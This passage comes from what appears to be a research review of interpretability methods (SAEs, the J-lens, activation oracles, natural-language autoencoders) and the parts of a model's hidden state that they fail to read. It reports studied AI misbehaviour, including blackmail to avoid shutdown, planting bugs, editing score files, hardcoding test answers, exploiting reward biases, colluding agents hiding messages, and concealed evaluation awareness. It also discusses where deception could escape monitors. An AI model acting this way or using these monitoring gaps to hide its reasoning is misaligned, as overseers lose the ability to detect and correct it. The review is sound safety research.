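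The FVU was lower in Pythia-410M mostly because its denominator, the total variance, was 18 times as large, while the squared error per token was only 3.7 times as large. Relative to the length of the hidden state, the error grew from 51% to 58%, which agrees with the change in loss.

The evidence that behaviour gets worse in the larger model is weak. The uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap, and the SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens, which left many features unused. With 32 active features and ten times as much data, the order reversed: the loss rose by 10% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one.

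A comparison within Pythia-70M avoids most of these problems. Giving its eight-feature SAE five times as much data reduced the missing variance from 19% to 14% and halved the rise in loss, from 66% to 33%. Reconstruction and behaviour improved together here, but behaviour improved much more than the change in FVU would suggest.

SAEs can also be trained end-to-end, to preserve the model's output when ĥ replaces h instead of minimizing the distance between the two. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have a large reconstruction error but a low KL divergence. The model evidently doesn't need everything that an ordinary SAE is trained to reproduce.

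This doesn't mean their features better reflect the model's own computation. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed hidden states along individual feature directions, end-to-end features didn't affect the output more than ordinary SAE features did, and features from the basic end-to-end version affected it least. An end-to-end SAE may also preserve the output by making the later layers compute it differently from how they normally do.

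People also use SAE features to predict the effect of changing several at once, and a low FVU doesn't seem to help with this either. Suppose two features both indicate a plural subject, and either is enough to produce a plural verb. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both changes the verb, so adding up the separate effects wrongly predicts no change.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this happens. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed hundreds of subsets of them, and fitted a model that adds up the features' individual effects. Across 18 combinations of language model and task, this additive model left a median of only 1.5% to 8% of the variation in behaviour unexplained at the layers they focused on.

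They then compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B on three tasks. SAEs with more accurate reconstruction, meaning a lower FVU, did not lead to fewer predictions of joint effects in the wrong direction. The correlation between FVU and these mistakes was close to zero, between −0.11 and −0.01. The share of variation that the additive model left unexplained was more strongly correlated with the mistakes, at 0.27 to 0.43, but this is partly expected because that share measures the failure of the same model.

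Ma and colleagues kept the SAE error in place throughout, so every edit started from the real hidden state. Their result therefore concerns how well the features explain behaviour when the model still has access to that error. An SAE could pass this test and still omit something the model needs.

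## Could deception or other safety-relevant computation sit in the unread part?

Some signs of deception are in the unread part, although we don't know whether models use them there. In one test, about three quarters of the signal a deception probe picks up was in the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The Jacobian lens (J-lens) looked more promising in audits of Claude models, where words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the lens before the model wrote anything of the kind. But it did not reliably show whether another model thought it was being tested, after researchers had trained that model not to say so.

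### The argument for relying on the J-space

Developers would like to conclude from a quiet J-lens that a model has no harmful plan. This conclusion rests on three premises:

1. A harmful plan requires flexible inference over several steps.
2. Flexible inference passes through a component of the hidden state that can be put into words.
3. The readout captures that component.

Even if each premise holds for most harmful plans, a sizeable share of them could remain unreadable. If 90% of harmful plans required flexible inference, 90% of those passed through such a component, and the readout captured 90% of the ones that did, about 73% of harmful plans would be readable. Someone would still have to recognize the words in the readout as a warning.

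These premises matter when the lens shows nothing, because when it shows "fraud", a developer can investigate without relying on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), for example, uses the lens to test whether models believe the false statements they are given or merely go along with them. The models' answers couldn't settle this, especially after training had rewarded the models for not citing the tag that marks the statement. So the experimenters counted how often words related to falsity appeared in the J-lens, and took a low count to mean that the model treats the statement as true. But the count would also be low if the model represented its doubt in a form that the lens misses.

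### Do harmful plans require flexible inference?

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. To attempt blackmail, the model has to connect these two facts and work out how to use the affair to prevent the shutdown. It is unlikely to have a ready-made routine for this unless its training included very similar cases.

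Other harmful behavior needs much less. A coding model that has often been rewarded for hardcoding the answers to visible tests may do so whenever it sees tests, much as Claude breaks lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. A scheme can also start flexible and become routine with practice. A model that reasons in writing can spread the steps over its text so each one needs little inference in the hidden states, though a monitor that reads the text might catch the scheme. The premise is most plausible when a scheme is new to the model and the model works it out without writing anything down.

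### Does flexible inference pass through a readable component?

Clamping the J-lens coordinates blocked most of the effect that edits outside the J-space had on Claude's two-hop answers about harmless facts, so those edits acted mostly through the J-space. There is less evidence about the kinds of inference that deception requires.

Concealment requires a model to represent something while leaving it out of its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a simple version of this. Claude read 63 descriptions, such as one of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different one. The experimenters removed the J-lens vector for "France" between 38% and 54% of the way through the model. Claude could still name France as well as before when asked for the country described, but it was about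 five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Suppressing the vector for another country had a much smaller effect. Avoiding a word on request therefore seems to depend on the J-space, although it is far from lying.

The blackmail scenario provides more direct evidence. While Claude read the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", suggesting it had recognized the scenario as artificial. The experimenters removed the J-lens vectors for 28 such tokens at every position, in the layers where the lens is readable, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

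| | Unedited | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude states in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the edit had no effect on blackmail and the runs were independent, the chance that all 13 attempts would fall in the edited runs would be about 1 in 8,000. The vectors for these words therefore affect a safety-relevant decision, though it is less clear how. They may carry Claude's recognition of the test, or, as Neel Nanda objected, removing them may only stop Claude from writing about the test. Claude still declined in most of the edited runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

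The experiment also doesn't show that the blackmail plan passes through the J-space, because the experimenters removed words about testing, not words about the plan. A follow-up could also remove "leverage" and "threat" from the edited runs and check whether the 13 attempts disappear.

A training experiment gives a rough idea of how much honest behavior depends on concepts that can be read with the lens. The researchers took unfinished tasks, added a request to reflect, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to respond with ethical principles, but didn't train its behavior in the tasks themselves. They then tested whether it would admit to planting a software bug and whether it would follow a hidden instruction to deceive a user. Finally, they removed the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection whose readings had risen during training. The table gives dishonesty scores from 0 for full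 disclosure to 1 for outright deception.

| | Before training | Before training, vectors removed | After training | After training, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the vectors undid almost all the improvement. In the second, removing them made both versions of the model less honest, but the trained one still scored 0.25 lower than the untrained one, so about three quarters of the original gap of 0.33 remained. The remaining gap may depend on words that weren't on the list, or on something the lens doesn't capture.

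The facts used in a plan may also be carried in a form that is harder to read, since copying from the context in Qwen3-8B depends heavily on directions that barely show up in a vocabulary readout.

### What the lens showed in audits

The remaining premise is that the readout captures the component. The best evidence for it comes from audits in which Anthropic researchers compared Claude models' behavior with the J-lens output at the time.

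| What happened | Words in the J-lens |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair and the planned shutdown | "leverage", "threat", "survival" |
| Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its answer | "fake", "injection", "fraud" |
| Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one | "panic", then "fake" |
| Opus 4.6 edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
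| Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong output | "hiding", "secret" |
| Opus 4.6 let a subagent approve its action and used this as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

The timing of the readouts is encouraging. In the blackmail scenario, "leverage" appeared before Claude had produced any tokens. In the planted-bug case, "fake" appeared as the model wrote "add", before its text contained any word related to deception.

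However, a list of words doesn't show how they fit together. "Fake" referred to someone else's fabrication in the search results case and to the model's own in the bug case. "Leverage" appeared in a scenario where the unedited model never attempted blackmail, so the word shows that Claude noticed an opportunity but not that it intended to use it. These cases were also selected, so they show that the lens can reveal such reasoning but not how often it does.

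Two models with implanted flaws allow a more systematic test. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its answers to 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while it showed almost none for a normal model. But these words were already common when the model had only been trained on invented documents about cheating, before it was rewarded for cheating in coding practice. They also appeared when there was no test to cheat on. They are therefore more useful for flagging a suspect model than for detecting a particular act of cheating.

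The other model had a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers. The J-lens showed "reward" or "bias" even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions, so a developer using only that lens would have missed this sign.

The researchers also used the lens to detect evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Their detector takes the average J-lens log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with a natural-language autoencoder, in which one model learns to describe a hidden state in prose and another learns to rebuild the state from the description. The autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness. The detector separated these from a sample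 of the other positions with an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance.

If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary positions would catch about 86 of the 198 but raise about 4,700 false alarms. The comparison also can't reveal anything that both methods miss, because the labels come from another readout.

In a separate test, an AI investigator used J-lens readings to check 18 claims about what Claude had represented in six transcripts. It scored about as well as it did with the autoencoder on four transcripts but much worse on the other two. In one of these two, a user wrote in English and Claude answered in Russian. According to the autoencoder, Claude represented the user as Russian from the start of the message. The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens there, and the investigator concluded that no such representation existed.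 The autoencoder's description may be false, but if it is correct, the lack of Russian-related tokens led the investigator to rule out a representation that was there.

### A cheating signal in the SAE error

SAE-based monitors also depend on the readout capturing the relevant component. Tiwari and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their study of truth probes. They took a deception probe that other researchers had released for layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and applied it to solutions to programming problems. Some were correct, while others hardcoded the answers to the visible tests and would fail hidden ones.

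The probe's score, or margin, is the inner product of the hidden state h with a fixed direction w. Since h is the sum of the SAE reconstruction ĥ and the error e, the margin splits exactly:

w · h = w · ĥ + w · e

3.84 = 1.00 + 2.84

The reconstruction kept only 26% of the margin, and the other 74% was in the error. That 74% is much larger than the error's share of the variance, which Delisle and Tan put at about 30% for similar SAEs two layers earlier, though on different text.

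Removing the 50 features that contributed most to the margin changed 33% of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction, but only 2% on the full hidden state. A developer who checked only the reconstruction would greatly overestimate how much of the signal those features carry.

The result shows that this particular detector relies mostly on something the SAE leaves out, but a smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean a lower detection rate. If the two kinds of code still score clearly apart on the reconstruction, a monitor could separate them with a lower threshold. A new probe trained on the reconstruction might also find the same information in other features. And part of the 2.84 could be the same for both kinds of code, which would raise the score without helping to tell them apart.

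Tiwari and colleagues removed features and measured the effect on the probe, not on the code Qwen writes, so their result doesn't show that Qwen uses the signal to cheat. The probe also read existing solutions, so it may respond to what hardcoded answers look like rather than to an intention to cheat.

A better test would take the SAE errors from a run where the model is about to hardcode the answers and insert them into a run where it is about to solve the problem properly. If the model then hardcoded the answers instead, the errors would contain something it uses. A similar swap in Gemma 2 2B showed that SAE errors influence whether the model chooses a singular or plural verb. The Qwen result also comes from one probe, one layer and one SAE, so we can't tell how typical it is.

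### A model trained not to mention tests

To measure how often a monitor misses evaluation awareness, researchers need to know when the model has recognized a test, even if it doesn't say so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark this recognition with a section sign (§). They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that print the sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on edited examples whose answers kept the sign but whose reasoning mentioned neither evaluations nor the sign.

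When its system prompt identified it as one of these models, the trained model printed the sign in almost every answer on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two standard question sets, and in 15% of ordinary user conversations from WildChat. When the prompt added that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on all 14 datasets where the researchers tried this. So the sign seems to reflect more than the format of a question.

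Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the hidden state just before the model began reasoning. They used a J-lens made from the original Qwen model and computed a score from its readings in 22 ways, using different word lists and formulas. The table gives the AUROC for Anthropic's version of the score and for the best of the 22.

| Test set | Anthropic's score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
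| WildChat conversations | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Triggers | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Even the higher figures overstate the lens's performance, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best score by its results on these same test sets. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. The alternatives did no better overall. The best of ten linear probes had a median of 0.66, and an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about hidden states, had 0.63.

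The two columns use the same lens, so their results differ only because of the choice of words and formula. A monitor can therefore fail to recognize a warning even when the lens's output contains one.

The rest of the failure might arise because the model recognizes some tests only later, during its reasoning, in which case no reading at this point could predict the sign perfectly. The lens might also fit the trained model less well than the original.

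Or printing the sign may have become partly automatic. The model tended to print it on prompts that the original Qwen had described as looking like test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on those it had flagged as possible tests of its behavior (−0.09). If the model learned to link a typical question format directly to the sign, the idea of an evaluation might never enter the J-space. The effect of saying "not an evaluation" shows that this can't be the whole explanation.

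### Agents that collude

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, tested whether the J-lens reveals secret cooperation. They used NARCBench, a benchmark in which four copies of a model work on a task together. In some runs, two of the four have private instructions to work against the task. They read the J-lens of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, just before each agent replied, and looked for words about misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among the top ten tokens in the middle layers.

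At least one such word appeared for 86 of 100 colluding agents, and for 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions instead. Remorse separated the two groups best, appearing for 51 colluders and 3 honest counterparts. In one scenario, the colluders had to cast doubt on an audit of a biased hiring system. As one of them wrote "significance", the lens showed "misinterpret" and a Chinese word for "mislead". Neither appeared for the honest counterpart reading the same text.

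The 86% rate would probably be lower for new cases, because Molinari and Bettineschi drew their word lists from lens readings of the same colluders. The colluders' instructions also contained the plan, so the lens may partly have shown what they had just read. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the lens would reveal a plan that a model devised by itself.

A second method, J-PACT, needs no word list. It rebuilds each agent's hidden state from a few J-lens vectors and calculates each token's share of the total weight, z. It then looks for tokens that two agents share more with each other than with the rest:

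shared(i, j) = √(z_i × z_j)

excess(i, j) = shared(i, j) − the average of shared(i, k) and shared(j, k) over all other agents k

Suppose the token "secret" has a share of 0.16 for agent A, 0.09 for B, 0.01 for C and 0 for D. The shared value for A and B is √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.12. A and B have shared values of 0.04 and 0.03 with C, and 0 with D. The average of these four values is 0.0175, and A and B's value exceeds it by about 0.10. J-PACT counts negative excesses as zero, averages the excess over tokens, layers and rounds of conversation, and reports the pair with the highest result.

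The table compares its average AUROC in four models with the averages for a simple list of suspicious words, also read through the J-lens, and for probes trained on examples of collusion.

| Type of scenario | J-PACT | Word list | Trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core (agents with similar roles) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Steganography (messages hidden in small talk) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transfer (agents with different roles) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

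J-PACT assumes that honest agents have no reason to share concepts only with each other. That assumption fails when, for example, one agent writes code and three others review it. J-PACT then does no better than guessing. The Transfer scenarios also gave it only one reading per agent instead of several.

In the steganography scenarios, one agent uses innocent remarks as a code to tell another whether the card count in a game is "negative", "neutral" or "hot". Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the J-lens coordinates for "Negative" and "HOT" in the receiver, at every position except the one that produces its answer. With a slightly strengthened swap, the receiver read 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% with no swap and at most 2% when random words were swapped. They conclude that the receiver decodes the message through its J-space.

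A true exchange should also have turned hot hands into negative ones, but the receiver read none of the 42 hot hands as negative. The edit may have pushed its answers towards "hot", and random words don't control for this because they aren't possible answers. The swap also covered the part of the prompt where the agents agreed on their code, so it could have changed the code itself rather than how the receiver decoded it.

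### Accident, routine and training

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives two main reasons why J-space monitoring might not be sufficient. A misaligned behavior might become automatic if training has reinforced it often enough, and the key concept of a plan might have no single-token name. A third kind of gap can arise when training rewards a model for keeping something hidden. These gaps have different causes and call for different responses.

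The J-lens can miss a concept by accident because the concept's name isn't a single token. "Blackmail", for example, isn't a single token in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens shows only "black". A template lens partly closed this gap and showed "blackmail" in full. To build it, the researchers took about 12,700 common words, averaged the hidden states at places where each word was about to appear, and adjusted each average to set it apart from other words. On questions with an unspoken intermediate concept, the J-lens did much worse when the concept's name had more tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

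The template lens also has weaknesses, such as a tendency to skip ahead to the answer, which the tuned lens shares. But an accidental gap exists whether or not the model is deceptive, so a readout built differently has a fair chance of covering it. The cheating signal in Qwen's SAE error may fall in such a gap, since an ordinary linear probe could read it.

A better J-lens may not help detect a behavior that has become routine, because the relevant concept may never enter the J-space. SAEs or probes might still detect it elsewhere in the hidden state. Asking the model about it could also help, since Claude's count of the characters in a line appeared in the lens when a question required it.

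It is uncertain how often harmful behavior becomes routine in this sense. In the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" became more common in the lens after it practiced cheating. That is mildly reassuring, but the model may still have cheated in a way that didn't depend on those words.

Training creates the gap that is hardest to close. If developers penalize a model whenever its text or its readings look deceptive, it can avoid the penalty equally well by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way the monitor misses. The more of the hidden state a readout leaves unread, the more room there is for undetected deception. The model Donnelly and colleagues built is only a mild example, because its training rewarded silence in its written reasoning, not in the J-lens, and it still printed a visible sign.

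Training on text can also change J-lens readings. After the training in ethical reflection, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in Claude's J-space, even when no one asked it to reflect. Its behavior also improved, but readings and behavior might not always change together.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the readout out of training, or by checking the model with a second readout that wasn't used in training. But if training rewarded a model for escaping detection, a high detection rate in earlier tests is weak evidence about that model. Its developer would want a limit on how much the unread part could affect the model's behavior, whatever that part contains.

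## How could the unread part be bounded?

Mathematical proofs can set a strict limit on how much the unread part affects a model's behavior, but the paper that introduced this approach gives such proofs only for one-layer models on a toy task. In large models, experiments can show that the unread part contains some information or has some effect, but they can't rule out that it does more.

### Lower and upper bounds

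A lower bound states that the remainder matters at least a certain amount, and an upper bound states that it matters at most a certain amount. Probes and swaps give only lower bounds. If a probe trained on the remainder recognizes plural subjects 90% of the time, the remainder contains at least that much information about them. If swapping the remainder changes 30% of a model's answers, it can affect at least those answers. In both cases,

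largest effect found ≤ largest effect possible

More tests can raise the lower bound on the unread part, but they can't reduce the upper bound. A failed probe or swap doesn't show that nothing is there, and the property that matters may be one nobody has thought to test. The floor that Engels and colleagues extrapolated for SAE error is also a lower bound, because it estimates how much an SAE will always miss.

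One can calculate an upper bound from the size of the remainder or from its average effect. Both calculations give very loose limits.

### How much a small remainder can contribute

Suppose a monitor computes the inner product of the hidden state h with a direction w of length 1. The remainder r contributes w · r to that score, and

|w · r| ≤ ‖r‖

The two sides are equal when the remainder lies exactly along w. If the remainder has 10% of the state's squared length, its length is √0.1, or about 32%, of the state's length. So a remainder that looks negligible by squared length can still have a component along a single direction that is about 32% as long as the state.

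For comparison, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of the state with a random direction is typically 1/√4,096, or about 1.6%, of the state's length. The remainder can therefore contribute about 20 times as much to one direction as the entire state typically contributes to a random one. To bring the limit down to that typical size, a readout could leave out at most 1/4,096, or 0.024%, of the squared length. The published SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 miss at least 5% of the variance, which is a different measure from squared length, but 5% is about 200 times 0.024%.

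A remainder could line up with an important direction, even though this would be unlikely by chance, because training doesn't set directions at random. In Qwen3-8B, an SAE's error supplied 74% of a deception probe's margin. The 10% might also be an average, in which case one token in 20 could have a remainder as long as the state itself if the others averaged about 5%.

### How much a small average effect can hide

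Suppose replacing the state with its readout changes the output by 0.01 nats of KL divergence on average. This would be an excellent result, since SAE reconstructions raised the loss by at least 0.08 nats in all nine models Delisle and Tan tested.

KL divergence is never negative, so large values at a few tokens are possible only if the others are small enough to keep the average down. Over 10,000 tokens, the total is 100 nats, and all of it could fall on one token. More generally,

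share of tokens with a KL divergence of at least x ≤ average KL divergence / x

A change of 100 nats is far more than it takes to reverse a model's decision. If the model is choosing between two tokens and the probability of one falls from 99% to 1%, the KL divergence is about 4.5 nats. An average of 0.01 nats would allow this at one token in 450, so an answer of 900 tokens could contain two such reversals.

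Averages can't rule out a rare but severe failure, such as a harmful action that a model takes only after an unusual trigger. They also can't rule out a decisive change at one token in a long, otherwise unaffected answer. The same is true of an attribution graph's completeness score when researchers average it over many prompts.

If a researcher draws 30,000 independent tokens and finds no large change even among the worst tokens, we can be 95% confident that large changes affect fewer than one token in 10,000. This bound applies only to text of the same kind, and ordinary text may contain no situation that would lead the model to deceive anyone.

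### Testing where the remainder should matter

A better test is to replace the hidden state with its readout on tasks that seem likely to depend on the missing part, and to report the worst cases as well as the average. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, removing SAE errors from most layers almost eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb form, a failure that could easily go unnoticed in the average loss.

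Experiments that remove the readable part show the same contrast. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the heaviest ablation of J-lens content reduced Claude's accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while similar ablations left most predictions on ordinary text unchanged.

A lighter ablation changed how Claude describes experience. The researchers asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, and a language model graded whether the answers used experiential language. The ablation greatly reduced the scores of three Claude models, while control edits of the same size had little effect. The answers became more detached and mechanical but stayed fluent, so a test of fluency alone would have missed the change. Claude's descriptions of someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years changed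 in the same way.

Replacement can also exaggerate the damage if an unfamiliar state disrupts the model. For someone seeking reassurance, that is safer than understating the damage. If a reconstruction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model evidently didn't need the missing part of that state for that task. But it might have got the same information from another layer or token position, so a strict test would replace the states everywhere at once.

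The method also depends on knowing which tasks to choose. It works poorly for the J-space because the J-space component accounts for so little of a hidden state that inserting it alone would probably cause a general breakdown.

### Swapping remainders between inputs

Resampling keeps the state closer to normal by replacing the remainder with one from another input:

h′ = ĥ(x) + r(x′)

Here x is the input under test, x′ is the other input, and ĥ is the part of the state that the readout accounts for. If the readout captures everything that matters for a behavior, the behavior should stay the same after the swap. Swaps of this kind have shown that two readouts miss information that affects behavior. Exchanging the dark parts of different sequences almost stopped Qwen3-8B from copying, and exchanging SAE errors between singular and plural sentences shifted Gemma's verb predictions.

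A random x′ can still produce an impossible combination. If a model always stores the same number in two coordinates and a readout returns only the first, replacing the second coordinate of (2, 2) with that of (5, 5) gives (2, 5), which never occurs in a normal run.

One remedy is to choose an x′ whose readout matches x's. In this example, a matching state would also have the same second coordinate, so the swap would change nothing, which is the right result because the readout already contains the number. In a real model, exact matches are rare, and the researcher would have to accept close ones.

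If 3,000 independent swaps changed no answers, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such swaps would change one. This bound applies only to one kind of swap, one behavior and one kind of input. The test could also miss anything that every remainder in the pool contains. For example, if a model pursued a hidden goal in every conversation, swapping remainders might leave that goal in place.

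### Planting a secret

Researchers can measure how often a readout misses something by training a model to have a known secret. If the hidden states contain the secret but the readout doesn't reveal it, that counts as a miss.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test copies of a model trained to answer questions about its hidden states. Each copy, called an activation oracle, receives a question with placeholder tokens, and the researchers insert the hidden states into the oracle's residual stream at those positions after its second layer. They trained the oracles on about a million examples, made up of questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting nearby words.

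In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In another, Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. On both tests, the best earlier interpretability methods relied on the logit lens. The table shows how often each method found the secret.

| Planted secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier interpretability method |
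|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |

The oracles did better, but they still failed to name the secret word 79% of the time. These figures don't transfer easily to other tests, even tests that use the same game. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.6% on a secret-word task. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports finding the word 94% of the time in the versions of Qwen3-8B that gave hints most readily. The models, words, prompts and choice of hidden states all differ.

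It is also hard to confirm that the secret was in the states. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes that identified the word almost perfectly, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. But each word belonged to particular trained copies of the model, and the same copies appeared in the probes' training and test data, so the probes may have detected the copy rather than the word.

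### Readers with blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle does worse if it trains on the model it will later inspect. They compared three kinds of oracle on models that had trained only on the word game and were willing to give hints.

| Model whose states the oracle saw in training | Hidden word found |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% |
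| A version hiding the same word | 35% |

The word was still decodable from the third oracle's own hidden states, so the oracle received the information but didn't report it. Differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and these models were harder for every oracle. The result matters for audits because an oracle may learn to leave out a hidden goal that is present throughout its training.

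Oracles can also succeed without reading much from the state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many successes to text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that. An oracle may also answer from its general knowledge. On three tasks where text inversion couldn't help, the released Qwen3 oracles were at or near chance. When predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem, for example, they produced the same few numbers regardless of the problem.

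One of the three tasks was to detect whether a model had changed its answer to please the user. Bauer and colleagues argue that oracles do poorly on such tasks largely because they tend to answer "No". On a similar task, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83, so its output scores contained information that its answers did not. Donnelly and colleagues also used these scores when they asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in "evaluation" or "deployment". They averaged over both orders of the two words because an oracle may favor whichever comes last.

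Longer answers are hard to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from the released oracles were too generic to verify. It also finds that the confidence stated in an oracle's answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

Agreement between repeated answers is a better guide. On their secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. The answers they kept were right 94.3% of the time, but they kept answers for only 19.4% of the cases, so the filtered oracle named the right word in about 18% of all cases. Filtering makes the oracle's answers much more trustworthy, but a case where no answer passes the filter is almost no evidence that a secret is absent.

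Secrets planted by brief training on one narrow task may be easier to find than goals a model acquires over its whole training. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem for two of their three kinds of secret by making ordinary conversation 90% of the training data. Goals acquired naturally could still have a different form, so a low miss rate on planted secrets would not bound the miss rate on these goals.

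### Rebuilding a state from prose

A natural-language autoencoder has a measurable share of variance explained, because its verbalizer describes the hidden state in prose and its reconstructor estimates the state from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the two together to minimize the squared reconstruction error. An activation oracle has no such measure because it doesn't reconstruct the hidden state.

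An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the states from the guesses. The reconstructions usually explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

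The remainder is therefore 20% to 40% of the variance. That is larger than the error of most current SAEs, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescaled every state to the same length, which reduces the influence of tokens with massive activations.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. The researchers checked claims about the model's input text, since nobody can directly check claims about its internal processing. For example, a description might correctly identify the subject as Korean historical records but name a source that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims barely changed as reconstruction improved.

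*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The table includes Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Claims about the text judged plausible |
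|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 64% of themes, 28% of named entities, 24% of details |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary start | 70% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false start | 68% | 0.7% |

Only the two Qwen rows are strictly comparable, because different models judged the claims for Claude and Qwen. Those two rows show that an autoencoder can explain nearly the same variance with about a tenth as many plausible claims. Even in the ordinary version, the share of claims judged plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage of training, while reconstruction was improving.

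The experimenters suggest that a few accurate words account for most of the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else. An autoencoder that began with only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the end of the passage, still explained 67% of the variance. The false claims might also be related to the real text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to use.

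Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which makes a code in the exact wording unlikely. But translation would preserve a systematic falsehood, so this test doesn't show whether the descriptions' claims are true.

The descriptions' broad themes were right more often than their details, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

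The autoencoders can still reveal things that other readouts miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI investigator audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed biases in the system scoring its answers and hid that it was doing so. With an autoencoder, the investigator could discover the cause of this behavior without access to the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that the model was exploiting known biases.

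The same study shows that this method can easily miss its target. The output of an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the biases of the scoring system. The output of one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned the individual habits but not what connected them.

In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was being tested, so the autoencoder's descriptions could be compared with the model's own text. The belief appeared less often in the descriptions than in the text. Part of the gap arose because the researchers sampled only 50 random tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement didn't mention a test.

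Coverage is also limited because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. The researchers find it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They add that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

### Proofs of performance

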